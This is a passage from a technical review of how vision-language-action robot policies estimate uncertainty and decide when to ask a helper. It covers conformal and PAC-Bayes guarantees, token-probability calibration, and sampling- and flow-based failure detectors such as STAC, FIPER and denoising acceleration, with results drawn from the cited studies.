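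This guarantee doesn't limit how much help the robot uses. In *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026) aim to minimize the ask rate while keeping the failure rate within its limit. On LIBERO's long tasks, they set $\pi_0$-FAST a target of 40% success. The robot reached 42.7%, up from 34.2% without help, but it asked at 66% of its decision points. The guarantee also holds only for the helper used in the test, which in this experiment was a separately trained policy. A person might do better or worse.

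### Why the episode is the unit

Counting all these rates per prediction instead of per episode would make them look much better. $\pi_0$ makes about 100 predictions in a one-minute episode. If each had a 1% chance of a false alarm, independently of the others, the robot would interrupt the helper needlessly at least once in 63% of successful episodes.

Successive predictions within an episode are not independent. One hundred episodes with 100 predictions each contain 10,000 scores, but a badly placed camera in one episode may throw off all 100 of its scores. Farid and colleagues therefore treat each episode as a single data point, as KnowNo does, and record its outcome and whether an alarm came in time. With a failure score, each episode contributes only its highest score.

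Luo and colleagues calibrate on single moments, which is valid if no two calibration examples come from the same driving scene. The guarantee then applies to each new moment separately, and missed warnings may cluster. They argue that such clustering matters little to a driver who is rarely in danger, but may matter to a company with a large fleet.

### The labels each promise needs

| Promise | Labels |
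|---|---|
| Right option in the set | The right option at every choice |
| Few false alarms | Outcome without help; only successes set the threshold |
| Few misses | Outcome without help, and the step or moment at which help was needed |
| Stated confidence is accurate | Outcome without help, for successes and failures |
| Robot and helper rarely fail | Outcome with the helper at work |

Outcomes are the easiest labels to collect in a simulator. But when a helper takes over a real robot, no one can see how the episode would have ended without help. So Farid and colleagues repeated each drone flight that their predictor had stopped, with the predictor turned off, to see whether the drone would have crashed.

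Identifying the moment when help was needed takes judgment. Podolinsky and colleagues define it as the point where the mistake behind the failure becomes apparent or, if there is no single mistake, where a human operator would take over. They used a Gemini model to mark this point on video, for about one cent per failed episode. This makes a bound on misses affordable, provided the model's labels agree with the judgment of the people who will be helping.

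Testing the robot and helper together takes the most work, because changing the threshold changes when the helper steps in and so what happens afterwards. Liu and colleagues therefore reran every calibration episode for each threshold they considered, which is practical in a simulator but would be slow with a person helping.

Developers often have many expert actions from demonstrations, but these do not establish any of the five promises for a VLA's movements. Liu and colleagues use expert actions to train their uncertainty score and base the guarantee on episode outcomes.

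If a robot will work with a known helper, the guarantee should cover the failure rate of the robot and helper together, and the ask rate should be reported with it. If the helper is not yet known, the best substitute is to bound both false alarms and misses, because neither depends on who helps.

### An average guarantee or one for the set in hand

The robot in the table raised six false alarms in 70 successes, a rate of 8.6%, which is under its limit of 10%. But a robot whose true rate is exactly 10% would raise six or fewer 44% of the time. To be 90% sure that the true rate is below 10%, the developer would need to see three or fewer.

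Standard conformal prediction does not offer this kind of assurance because its error rate, like KnowNo's coverage, is an average over calibration sets. *Perceive With Confidence* (2024) points out that a guarantee on this average strictly requires a fresh calibration set for every new test.

The difference is large for missed failures because failures are scarce. The lowest miss rate that conformal prediction can enforce with $N$ failures is $1/(N+1)$, according to *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025). Nineteen failures are therefore enough to enforce a 5% miss rate, if the developer sets the threshold at the lowest score among them. For a particular set of 19, however, the chance that the true miss rate exceeds 5% is $0.95^{19}$, or 38%, and the chance that it exceeds 10% is 14%. To be 95% sure of staying under 5% with this rule, the developer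 needs 59 failures.

Podolinsky and colleagues saw the effect with a VLA on LIBERO-X, a harder variant of LIBERO. Over 14 runs with a conformal target of 10%, the false-alarm rate averaged 9.3%, but only 8 runs met the target. Some of that scatter comes from the test sets, which were about as small as the calibration sets. They then used a method that jointly bounds false alarms and misses, with 90% probability for the particular calibration set used, and gives no threshold if the data cannot support the guarantee. With false alarms limited to 20%, the most they could guarantee in at least half the runs was catching 35% of failures in time. Both limits held on new episodes of familiar tasks in all seven runs that got a threshold. With false alarms limited to 10%, no run got a threshold.

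Farid and colleagues had made the case for set-specific guarantees in 2022. In a simulated toy problem, they showed that conformal predictors met a 5% limit on average while many individual predictors broke it. Their alternative uses PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds the error of a trained predictor with probability $1-\delta$ over the training sets:

$$\text{true error} \le \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{D + \ln(2\sqrt{N}/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

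Here $N$ is the number of training episodes, and $D$ measures how far training moved the predictor from its starting point, which was fitted on separate data. Strictly, the bound covers the average error of a family of slightly varied networks, and the robot draws one network from that family.

The drone experiment used 10,000 simulated environments to fit the starting point and another 10,000 to compute the bound. The policy crashed in 25% of environments. The theory guaranteed that the predictor would be wrong in at most 12.8% of environments, and the measured error was 10.1%. In 15 real flights, the predictor was wrong once, when it raised a false alarm. The experiment with an arm grasping mugs used 5,000 environments for each stage. Its three bounds were between 8.7% and 14.2%, each about three percentage points above the error measured in simulation.

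This method needs a lot of data. Even with $D=0$ and $\delta$ at 1%, the square root adds 2.2 percentage points for 10,000 episodes and 19.5 points for 100. Farid and colleagues also say that statistical methods in general are limited when a policy is very reliable, such as one that succeeds 99.9% of the time. Collecting the 59 failures needed for a 5% limit on misses takes nearly 2,000 episodes with a policy that succeeds 97% of the time, and about 59,000 with one that succeeds 99.9%.

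## Measuring uncertainty from action-token probabilities

The robot needs an uncertainty score to compare with a threshold, whichever error rate the developer decides to control. With every prediction, a token-based VLA assigns a probability to each token it could pick, and developers can compute a score from these probabilities. The model learned them by copying demonstrations, so they describe the next motion. Experiments are needed to determine whether they also predict the outcome of the task.

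### From seven probabilities to one number

Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, tested the simplest possible score. They take the probability of the selected token in each action dimension and average over the dimensions:

$$c = \frac{p_1 + p_2 + \cdots + p_D}{D}.$$

Here $p_d$ is the probability of the selected token in dimension $d$. OpenVLA has $D=7$ dimensions. Suppose its selected tokens have these probabilities:

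| Forward | Sideways | Up | Roll | Pitch | Yaw | Gripper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.99 |

The seven probabilities add up to 5.26, so their average is 0.75. Zollo and Zemel interpret this average as a 75% chance that the robot will complete the task. Other summaries give very different values. The minimum is 0.48, the maximum is 0.99, and the product, which is the model's probability for the whole action, is 0.11.

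They expect a link with success because a policy tends to assign high probability to its actions in familiar situations, where it also tends to succeed. The link is loose, though. If OpenVLA splits its probability evenly between two neighboring bins, its top probability is 50%, even though the two motions differ by only 1/256 of the range and either would probably work.

### Expected calibration error and the Brier score

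Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far stated confidence is from actual success. One sorts the $N$ episodes by confidence, divides them into $M$ bins of equal size, and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of its episodes that succeeded:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\,\mathrm{success}(B_m) - \mathrm{confidence}(B_m)\,\big|.$$

If one bin has 90% confidence and 80% success, and a second bin of equal size has 70% confidence and 74% success, the gaps are 10 and 4 percentage points, and the expected calibration error (ECE) is their average, 0.07.

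Zollo and Zemel used 12 bins for 500 episodes, or about 42 episodes per bin. If the true success rate is 80%, the observed rate in a bin of that size will vary by about six points by chance. Even a perfectly calibrated predictor would therefore score about 0.05 by this formula, and differences smaller than that mean little.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome. Unlike ECE, it reflects both calibration and how well a predictor distinguishes successes from failures. A predictor that assigns every episode the overall success rate $s$ has a Brier score of $s(1-s)$, which is a convenient baseline.

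### Confidence before the first movement

Zollo and Zemel tested four models on four LIBERO suites, plus versions of OpenVLA with weights compressed to 8 and 4 bits on three of the suites. They ran 500 episodes for each of the 22 combinations. They measured confidence at the first time step, before the robot moved, because a warning is most useful when nothing has gone wrong yet.

OpenVLA uses one token per action dimension, while MolmoAct may use several. UniVLA picks four codes from a codebook of 16, and a decoder turns the four together into motion. NORA compresses a whole action chunk into a sequence of tokens. In UniVLA and NORA, no single token corresponds to a direction of movement, so the score is an average over the tokens the model picked.

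| Model | Spatial | Object | Goal | LIBERO-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 83% / 0.088 | 88% / 0.060 | 76% / 0.151 | 53% / 0.381 |
| MolmoAct | 86% / 0.113 | 94% / 0.046 | 85% / 0.129 | 77% / 0.175 |
| UniVLA | 97% / 0.162 | 96% / 0.082 | 96% / 0.116 | 93% / 0.134 |
| NORA | 89% / 0.099 | 96% / 0.210 | 88% / 0.065 | 67% / 0.184 |

Each cell gives the success rate, then the ECE. For OpenVLA and MolmoAct, calibration was better on the suites where the robot succeeded more often. UniVLA and NORA did not clearly show this pattern. Zollo and Zemel suggest that training on tokens that stand for actual movements, rather than abstract codes, ties the probabilities more closely to success, but they did not test this explanation. Compressing OpenVLA's weights changed its ECE by at most about 0.03.

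UniVLA's calibration errors must be mostly underconfidence. It succeeded in 97% of the Spatial episodes, so its confidence had little room to exceed its success rate, yet the two differed by 16 points on average. A robot that used these confidence values to decide when to ask for help would ask for it on tasks it almost always completes.

The best way to summarize the token probabilities also depended on the model. The average did best overall across the four models, but the minimum worked better for MolmoAct and the maximum for UniVLA. For the three models other than UniVLA, the maximum gave an ECE equal to the failure rate, the same result as assigning 100% confidence every time.

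The Brier scores are less encouraging than the ECE. In all 22 combinations they were worse than $s(1-s)$, the score from always stating the success rate $s$. OpenVLA came close on LIBERO-Object, with 0.108 against 0.106, but scored 0.398 on LIBERO-10, where always stating 50% would have scored 0.25. The comparison with $s(1-s)$ is a little unfair because calculating the success rate requires recorded outcomes, which the token score doesn't use. A badly scaled score could still rank the failures correctly, which is all that a threshold requires.

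Other experiments suggest that action-token probabilities also rank failures poorly against successes. In tests by Francis-Meretzki and colleagues, simple summaries of these probabilities performed close to chance. *SAFE* reports similar results on tasks that were not used to train its failure predictors, where four such summaries had a ROC-AUC of 50% to 54% with OpenVLA and 58% to 69% with $\pi_0$-FAST.

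### More reliable halfway through than at the end

Confidence before the first movement is based on a single observation of the scene, so Zollo and Zemel also measured calibration at 100 points along each episode, for OpenVLA and its 8-bit version on three suites. In all six cases, calibration improved sharply until about halfway, then leveled off or worsened again towards its starting level. UniVLA behaved similarly. Confidence also differed most between successful and failed episodes at roughly the halfway point.

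Towards the end this difference disappeared. Once a robot has knocked a bottle off the table, the chance of success is close to zero, but the policy may still assign high probability to its next action. *SAFE* shows OpenVLA missing a grasp and then making the placing movement with an empty gripper.

A robot cannot wait for the halfway point because it does not know how long the episode will last. In LIBERO, a successful episode ends when the task is done and a failed one runs until the time limit, so the halfway point also comes at a later time in failed episodes. Zollo and Zemel suggest estimating progress from elapsed time or camera images.

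They illustrate the idea with a robot putting a wine bottle on a rack. Their rule stops the robot if its confidence is among the lowest 10% for that stage of the task and the gripper is near an object. The rule would have stopped the robot before it knocked the bottle over in one episode, but would have interrupted a grasp that succeeded in another. These are hand-picked examples, with no measured rate of either outcome.

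Confidence can also be combined across time steps. When Zollo and Zemel averaged it over all steps so far, the Brier score improved but ECE generally got worse. Failed episodes received relatively low confidence, but all the values clustered near the top of the scale. This trade-off is good for help requests, because a calibrated threshold can be set anywhere on the scale.

Averaging works less well on long tasks. *Shifting Uncertainty to Critical Moments* describes an "averaging trap", in which hundreds of uneventful steps dilute a brief burst of uncertainty at the decisive moment. When used to detect failures, the average entropy over a whole OpenVLA episode had a ROC-AUC of 85% on LIBERO-Spatial but 47% on LIBERO-10. Using the single most uncertain moment instead was even worse, since successful episodes also contain short bursts of uncertainty.

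The paper's remedy is to average the uncertainty over a sliding window and use the highest average. It also weights some action dimensions more than others and adjusts the weight of moments when the commands reverse direction. With windows of 93 and 100 steps and weights tuned on half of the episodes, the ROC-AUC on the other half rose to 94% on LIBERO-Spatial and 84% on LIBERO-10. The gripper had the highest weight, or tied for it, in every suite.

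Part of this improvement may come from episode length. If failed episodes run until time is up, they contain more windows, which tends to raise the maximum window score. The score also covers the entire episode, including the time after the failure, so these figures do not show that a warning would have come in time.

### Twenty wordings of one instruction

A VLA's confidence depends on how the instruction is worded, so Zollo and Zemel's first correction averages the confidence over 20 rephrasings. A language model writes the rephrasings, for example with "lift" or "grasp" in place of "pick up", and the policy runs once with each on the same camera image. The robot still acts on the original instruction.

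| Model and suite | ECE, original wording | ECE, average of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, Spatial | 0.088 | 0.053 |
| OpenVLA, Object | 0.060 | 0.036 |
| OpenVLA, Goal | 0.151 | 0.116 |
| NORA, Spatial | 0.099 | 0.092 |
| UniVLA, Spatial | 0.162 | 0.157 |
| MolmoAct, Spatial | 0.113 | 0.114 |

For OpenVLA, the error fell by 40% on two suites and by 24% on the third. The reduction held when Zollo and Zemel changed the request for rephrasings, and it generally grew with the number of rephrasings. The error barely changed for the other three models.

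The rephrasings also changed OpenVLA's first arm movement in 57% to 90% of cases, depending on the suite. Most differences were small, and the gripper command almost never changed.

An ECE of 0.036 is about what a perfectly calibrated predictor would score by chance on LIBERO-Object, so there is little error left to remove. But the rephrasings did little to help the confidence score identify failures. Across the 12 combinations of model and suite that Zollo and Zemel tested, the Brier score remained worse than that of always predicting the success rate in nine, and was better by about 0.001 or less in the other three. A developer who knows the success rate could therefore do about as well without running the policy 20 extra times.

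### Rescaling each action dimension

The second correction uses recorded outcomes. Platt scaling is a standard method that passes a confidence $c$ through an S-shaped curve, $\sigma(\alpha c+\beta)$, with $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. The developer fits $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to past episodes so that the output matches how often they succeeded. Zollo and Zemel found that a single curve doesn't suit all seven dimensions. Measured separately, the ECE of one dimension could be twice that of another, and no dimension was consistently the worst. They therefore fit a curve to each dimension before averaging:

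$$\tilde c = \frac{1}{7}\sum_{d=1}^{7} \sigma(\alpha_d\, p_d + \beta_d).$$

Tests of this action-wise Platt scaling covered OpenVLA, its compressed versions and MolmoAct on two suites. Each of 1,000 random splits used 100 episodes for fitting and 400 for testing. The method consistently gave a lower expected calibration error than ordinary Platt scaling, by almost 20% in some cases, and also outperformed three other standard corrections. It does not apply to UniVLA or NORA, whose tokens mix the action dimensions.

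Rescaling affects help requests less than one might expect from these numbers. Ordinary Platt scaling with a positive $\alpha$ does not change how episodes rank by confidence, so a robot that asks for help in the least confident 20% of episodes would ask in the same ones with or without it. Action-wise scaling can change the ranking because it changes how much each action dimension contributes to the confidence estimate. Zollo and Zemel did not test whether the new ranking identifies failures better, and none of their experiments included a helper.

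### INSIGHT: learning when to ask

Karli and colleagues did not look for a better average. Their system, INSIGHT, gives the whole sequence of token uncertainties to a small network and trains it to output a request for help. For each token that $\pi_0$-FAST produces, the program computes four features:

- the entropy, $-\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, where $p_k$ is the probability of token $k$
- the negative logarithm of the selected token's probability
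- an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty, which is high when the evidence is divided among several tokens
- an estimate of epistemic uncertainty, which is high when there is little evidence for any token.

The last two measures use the network's raw outputs, before it converts them into probabilities. The method treats the raw outputs of the top $K$ tokens as amounts of evidence $\alpha_k$ and sets the epistemic uncertainty to $K/\sum_k(\alpha_k+1)$. Two tokens with evidence of 2 each would give 0.33, and two with 200 each would give 0.005. In both cases, dividing the probability in proportion to the evidence would give each token 50%, so the entropy would be the same.

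A transformer with about 300,000 parameters reads the features of all the tokens in one action chunk and outputs a number between 0 and 1. If the number is high enough, the robot asks for help instead of executing the chunk. Karli and colleagues call one cycle of prediction and execution a step.

They trained the transformer with two kinds of labels. Step-level labels are the annotator's marks on single steps, which Karli and colleagues concede are subjective and take a lot of time. Episode-level labels record only success or failure. In that case the program combines the outputs $\ell_t$ for all the steps into one number for the episode:

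$$\tilde\ell = \frac{1}{\lambda}\log\sum_t e^{\lambda \ell_t}, \qquad \lambda = 6.$$

This is close to the highest single $\ell_t$, so the network learns to give a high output for at least one step of every failed episode and low outputs throughout successful ones. This training assumes that no step in a successful episode needed help, which is wrong whenever the robot made a mistake and recovered.

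### A promise kept to little purpose

The baseline was the conformal threshold on entropy, with a 20% limit on missed steps. The robot made 82% of the needed requests for help (recall), and 32% of its requests were needed (precision). The baseline judged only 48% of all steps correctly (accuracy). The transformer with step-level labels had a recall of 78%, a precision of 80% and an accuracy of 89%.

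These averages imply that about 27 of every 100 steps needed help. The rest of the table follows approximately:

| Rule | Needed requests | Needless requests | Missed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0 | 0 | 27 | 73% |
| Conformal threshold on entropy | 22 | 47 | 5 | 48% |
| Transformer, step-level labels | 21 | 5 | 6 | 89% |
| Transformer, episode-level labels | 5 | 1 | 22 | 76% |

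The threshold roughly met its recall target. Average recall was above 80%, but with a standard deviation of nine points over ten test rounds, some rounds must have fallen short. To reach this recall, the robot asked for help at about 69% of all steps. A robot that asked at random would need to ask at 82% of steps to match that recall, so using entropy avoided only about 13 requests per 100 steps. At the episode level, the same threshold flagged every episode, including all the successful ones.

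The transformer with step-level labels missed 22% of the steps that needed help, so it would have exceeded the guaranteed limit of 20%. Yet most people would prefer to work with it, since it made about a ninth as many needless requests and missed only about one more step in 100. A developer could set a conformal threshold on the transformer's output and would probably get the guarantee with far fewer requests. Karli and colleagues did not report this combination.

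The version with episode-level labels caught fewer than one in five of the steps that needed help, a weakness hidden by its 76% accuracy, which was higher than the conformal threshold's. It did better at predicting whether an episode would fail, the task it had learned, with 81% accuracy compared with 76% for the version with step-level labels.

### When the requests came

Karli and colleagues also recorded when each method triggered a help request during live episodes, which lasted about 15 steps. For this test they used a different conformal threshold, calibrated on episode-level labels.

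| | Conformal threshold | Transformer, step-level | Transformer, episode-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step of first request, failed episodes | 6.9 | 5.6 | 7.9 |
| Requests per successful episode | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.12 |
| Requests per failed episode | 1.7 | 7.1 | 1.6 |

Step-level labels produced the earliest requests, a little over a third of the way into a failed episode, but also the most interruptions of successful episodes. With episode-level labels, the method rarely interrupted a success but often detected failures late, sometimes only after progress had stalled. Karli and colleagues report no success rates with help, so it is unclear how many tasks a helper would have saved.

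### New positions, new objects and another robot

In another 469 episodes, the same arm did the same four tasks with objects in new places or positions and with some objects it had not seen. The conformal threshold's recall fell to 75%, below the guaranteed 80%, which is unsurprising because these episodes were not exchangeable with the calibration set. The recall of the transformer with step-level labels fell further, from 78% to 43%, and its accuracy fell from 89% to 69%. The version with episode-level labels caught only 10% of the steps that needed help.

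More varied training data also helped with a larger change, from a real arm to simulation. Karli and colleagues trained transformers on real-arm episodes and tested them on 500 simulated LIBERO episodes, in which a different copy of $\pi_0$-FAST controlled the robot. The transformer trained with step-level labels on only the original episodes detected 39% of the failed episodes. The one trained on both the original and the shifted episodes detected 72%, with an accuracy of 82%. A transformer trained on LIBERO episodes detected 91%.

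Success predictors don't always transfer to new robots and settings. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues trained one on OpenVLA's LIBERO-10 episodes and applied it to a real WidowX arm, where its ROC-AUC was 54%, barely above chance. Developers should expect to collect new labeled episodes for each robot and setting.

### Confident after the task is lost, and silent for flow-based policies

Imitation doesn't teach a policy to lose confidence when a task is going wrong, but additional training could. *CalVLA* (Godwin, 2026) paired moments from successful and failed OpenVLA episodes of the same task, matched by roughly how much of the episode had passed. Further training then pushed the average token probability at the successful moment at least 0.2 above that at the failed one.

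After retraining, the ROC-AUC of the policy's own confidence rose from 45% to 73% on 100 held-out LIBERO-10 episodes. Task success fell from 58% to an average of 55% over three training runs, a drop small enough to be chance. A simple linear predictor using the unmodified policy's internal state reached a ROC-AUC of 64%, and there is not enough data to tell whether the retrained policy is better. The linear predictor has the practical advantage of not changing the robot's behavior.

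A flow-based policy such as $\pi_0$ has no token probabilities, so none of these scores is available for it. Huang, Gu and colleagues (2026) give this as their reason for using the policy's internal state in *VLAConf*. The rephrasing method could still work, since it can average any confidence score, but the score would have to come from another source, perhaps from sampling several action chunks and measuring how much they disagree.

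## Measuring uncertainty by sampling several action chunks

A flow-based policy generates each action chunk from random noise, so a program can run it several times on the same observation and measure how much the chunks differ. This requires no extra training and works with any policy that generates actions from noise.

### From ten chunks to one number

1. The program holds the camera images, the instruction and the robot's state fixed.
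2. It draws $K$ chunks, each from its own random noise. Published experiments use between 2 and 256.
3. It divides each action dimension by a fixed scale, so that meters, radians and gripper commands become comparable.
4. It computes the spread of the chunks, often only over the commands that the robot will execute before it predicts again.

The simplest measure of spread is the total variance, averaged over the $H$ commands of a chunk and the $d$ numbers in each command:

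$$u = \frac{1}{Hd}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{j=1}^{d} \mathrm{Var}_k\big[a^{(k)}_{h,j}\big].$$

Here $a^{(k)}_{h,j}$ is the $j$-th number in command $h$ of sample $k$. *Look Where It Matters* (2026) uses the standard deviation instead and includes only the gripper's position, to capture uncertainty about where to move.

Variance does not distinguish two tight groups from a wide scatter. In the example of the pot with two handles, five samples go 10 cm left and five go 10 cm right, so their standard deviation is 10 cm. Ten samples spread evenly from 15.7 cm left to 15.7 cm right have the same standard deviation, but most of them would miss both handles. Entropy over clusters separates the two cases. The program groups samples that lie close together and computes

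$$E = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c,$$

where $p_c$ is the share of samples in cluster $c$. The five-five split gives $-2 \times 0.5 \ln 0.5 = 0.69$, while ten scattered samples, each in its own cluster, give $\ln 10 = 2.30$.

If the robot should fetch the red mug but all ten samples head for the blue one, the entropy is 0, the same as if all ten headed for the red one. The 0.69 is also ambiguous, because five samples heading for the red mug and five for the blue one would give the same value.

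A small number of samples can miss a cluster. If the policy chooses the right-hand handle 10% of the time, ten samples have a 35% chance of all choosing the left-hand one.

### Comparing successive chunks

Agia and colleagues introduced a different use of samples in 2024, in a monitor called Sentinel. If a policy predicts 16 commands and the robot executes 8 before predicting again, the last 8 commands of the old chunk cover the same moments as the first 8 of the new one. A policy that keeps changing its plan for those moments is probably in trouble. Sentinel's score for this, STAC (statistical temporal action consistency), draws many samples at both predictions and compares the two sets, $X$ and $Y$, on the overlapping commands:

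$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \operatorname{mean} k(x,x') + \operatorname{mean} k(y,y') - 2\operatorname{mean} k(x,y).$$

The similarity $k$ is 1 for identical movements and approaches 0 for distant ones. Two identical sets of movements score 0, and two tight groups that are far apart score nearly 2. STAC adds up these scores over the episode. Sentinel combines STAC with a vision-language model that uses video to answer questions about the task's progress.

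STAC's score is misleading when a policy settles on one of several good options. Suppose the old samples were split between the pot's two handles and the new ones all go to the right handle. The score jumps to 0.5, although the policy has only committed to one handle. STAC also misses consistent errors, so a policy that heads steadily for the wrong mug scores 0.

### FIPER: an alarm that needs two warnings

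Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, designed an entropy score for policies with several good options. Their system, FIPER, divides the space around the gripper into cells and counts how many of the $B$ samples fall into each cell at each future command. The action-chunk entropy (ACE) is the sum over the chunk:

$$s_{\mathrm{ACE}} = \sum_{i=0}^{H-1}\Big(-\sum_c p^i_c \log_2 p^i_c\Big).$$

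The logarithm has base 2, so an even split between two bins adds 1 to the score, instead of the 0.69 a natural logarithm would give. If ten samples fall in the same bin for each of the first three commands of an eight-command chunk and split evenly between two bins for each of the other five, the score is 5. The program scores each command separately because a single histogram over whole chunks would need far more samples.

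High entropy alone would cause many false alarms, because demonstrators act in different ways and a good policy copies that variety. FIPER therefore adds a detector of unfamiliar observations. A small network learns to reproduce the output of a second, randomly initialized network on observations from successful episodes. It is not trained on unfamiliar observations, so its error on them tends to be larger. This error alone would also cause false alarms, since policies can handle some unfamiliar scenes, so FIPER raises an alarm only when both scores exceed their thresholds.

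It sums each score over a sliding window of recent predictions, because policies often recover from one odd image but rarely from a long run of them. Without the window, the system flagged most successful episodes. Windows of 25 and 50 predictions gave the best results. In two of the five test tasks, no episode lasted 50 predictions, so the longer window covered every prediction since the start of the episode.

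Three of the tasks were simulated: sorting blocks, stacking blocks and pushing a T-shaped block. On real robots, an arm folded a rope into a pretzel and a mobile robot pushed a chair to a table. The policies were small single-task models, not VLAs. Römer and colleagues calibrated on 50 successful episodes per simulated task and 10 per real one, then tested on 1,540 episodes, most with changes such as different block sizes.

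| Rule | Failures flagged | Successes flagged | Average time of alarm, as share of maximum episode length |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIPER, best threshold | 92% | 35% | 30% |
| FIPER, conformal band | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| ACE alone | 92% | 44% | 25% |
| Unfamiliar observations alone | 89% | 55% | 18% |
| STAC | 52% | 17% | 42% |
| logpZO | 55% | 16% | 35% |

The logpZO baseline also measures how unfamiliar the observation is. Two other baselines, one based on clusters of familiar observations and one on familiar actions, were less accurate.

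FIPER's best threshold interrupted one in three successful episodes and has no guarantee on false alarms. The conformal band guarantees a limit on false alarms in successful episodes if conditions don't change. With this band, FIPER flagged about as many successes as STAC and logpZO and caught many more failures, but it raised the alarm later. It flagged 16% of successes, more than the limits of 1% to 10% for which Römer and colleagues calibrated, mainly because the test conditions had changed. They also chose each method's window and threshold type by its results on these same tasks, which makes all the figures somewhat optimistic.

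### What sampling costs

In a typical VLA, drawing 32 chunks takes less than 32 times as long as drawing one, because the samples can share a single pass over the images and instruction, as they do in *Look Where It Matters*. Only the part that turns noise into movement has to run again for each sample. With ten steps per chunk, that part computes 320 velocities instead of 10, partly in parallel.

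Sampling several action chunks is too slow for some VLAs. In *VLA-FAIL*, Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026) tested ACE and STAC with 32 samples on a fast consumer graphics card and found that neither could keep up with a moving robot, so they computed the scores afterwards from recordings. They also point out that a delay can cause problems because the robot then acts on older images.

Fewer samples may be enough. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* tested $\pi_{0.5}$ in 6,000 LIBERO-PRO episodes with changed positions, objects or surroundings. The variance of sampled actions separated failures from successes with a ROC-AUC of 81% with either two or five samples. ACE reached 84% with five samples.

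### The bend in a single path

Rao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Flow-Matching Uncertainty*, avoid extra samples by using the path from noise to action that the policy computes anyway. At stage $s$, which runs from 0 (noise) to 1 (finished action), an ideally trained policy has the velocity

$$v(x,s) = \frac{m(x,s)-x}{1-s},$$

where $m(x,s)$ is the average of all the actions that could still result from the current point $x$. If only one action is possible, $m$ never moves, and the path is a straight line at constant speed. With two handles, $m$ starts near the center of the pot and moves towards one handle as the noise disappears, so the path bends. The score, which Rao and colleagues call denoising acceleration, measures how much the velocity changes over the first $p$ steps, relative to its average size:

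$$\mathrm{accel}_p = \frac{p\sum_{t=1}^{p-1}\lVert v_t - v_{t-1}\rVert}{\sum_{t=0}^{p-1}\lVert v_t\rVert}.$$

The policy has already computed every $v_t$, so the score takes almost no extra time to compute. For failure detection, Rao and colleagues leave out the last step, where the velocity can change sharply for reasons unrelated to uncertainty.

In 12 combinations of model and benchmark, they compared the score to the largest distance between any two sampled chunks. The rank correlation was 0.38 to 0.83 for the full path, and 0.59 to 0.84 for the best choice of $p$ in each combination. The score is therefore a rough substitute for sampling. It can fail on a single path because it responds only to uncertainty along that path's direction.

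Rao and colleagues then tested it as a failure detector for four flow-based policies on LIBERO and on RoboCasa, a kitchen simulator, and for $\pi_{0.5}$ on a real two-armed robot sorting medical supplies. Every method raised an alarm when its score stayed above the usual level for long enough, with thresholds set for a 10% false-alarm rate. The sampling methods drew 32 chunks in simulation and 16 on the real robot. The table shows the share of failures each method flagged.

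| Score | $\pi_{0.5}$, LIBERO | $\pi_{0.5}$, RoboCasa | $\pi_{0.5}$, real robot | Average of all nine settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising acceleration | 85% | 49% | 94% | 69% |
| ACE | 85% | 30% | 79% | 58% |
| STAC | 90% | 6% | 38% | 57% |
| FIPER | 81% | 33% | 77% | 57% |
| Unfamiliar observations alone | 38% | 30% | 85% | 45% |

SAFE, which learns from labeled failures, averaged 64%. STAC failed on RoboCasa because $\pi_{0.5}$ executed each chunk to the end there, so successive chunks had no overlap to compare. FIPER did no better than ACE alone, so its second detector, which had helped on small policies, did not help on these VLAs.

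In simulation, denoising acceleration typically raised an alarm 18 to 34 chunks before time ran out, which would leave a helper time to act. But $\pi_{0.5}$ failed in only 3% of the LIBERO episodes. At the measured rates, about 49 alarms were right and 182 were wrong, so roughly four in five requests for help would have been unnecessary. Rao and colleagues found that many false alarms came from episodes where the robot stalled or missed a grasp and then recovered. A helper might not mind being called to some of those.

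Many of the missed failures were confident errors. In one, the robot turned on one burner when it should have turned off another, and its uncertainty score stayed low throughout. Other missed failures occurred in tasks that required great precision, such as pressing a small microwave button, where an error too small to affect the score was enough to cause failure.

On the two-armed robot, Rao and colleagues also computed a separate score for each arm. When an operator covered the left wrist camera, the left arm's score rose from 0.057 to an average of 0.095 and triggered an alarm after 1.2 seconds. The right arm's score took 16.5 seconds to trigger one. A help request could use this difference to indicate which arm needs attention.

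### VLA-FAIL's comparison on real robots

VLA-FAIL also avoids extra samples. Its first score, action chunk consistency (ACC), is a cheap relative of STAC that compares the single chunk the robot is following with the next one. If the robot executes $R$ of $H$ commands before predicting again, the score is

$$\hat s_t = \frac{1}{D(H-R)}\sum_{d=1}^{D}\frac{1}{v_d}\sum_{i=1}^{H-R}\big|a^{t-1}_{R+i,d} - a^{t}_{i,d}\big|.$$

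The program computes the score from the gripper's position, so $D=3$. Dividing by $v_d$, the range of the planned movement in direction $d$, makes a 1 cm disagreement count for more during a slow, precise motion than during a fast one. The program smooths the score heavily over time because even a good policy sometimes changes its plan.

The second score measures how far the policy's internal features are from those in its training data. The program computes the features from the same noise every time so that they don't vary at random. VLA-FAIL raises an alarm when either score is above its threshold, whereas FIPER raises one only when both of its warnings occur.

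Seligmann and colleagues tested $\pi_{0.5}$ and a smaller VLA, X-VLA, on six real tasks, including stacking, a long kitchen task and a drawer task, with about 80 episodes per policy and task. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes how often alarms are right across all possible thresholds. An uninformative score would have an area equal to the share of episodes that fail.

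With $\pi_{0.5}$, ACC averaged 83% over the six tasks, STAC 78%, the full VLA-FAIL 77%, the feature distance 72% and ACE 67%. A sixth method, which adds noise to the policy's chunk and measures how badly the policy restores it, averaged 71%. With X-VLA, STAC scored only 48%, while all the others scored between 91% and 95%.

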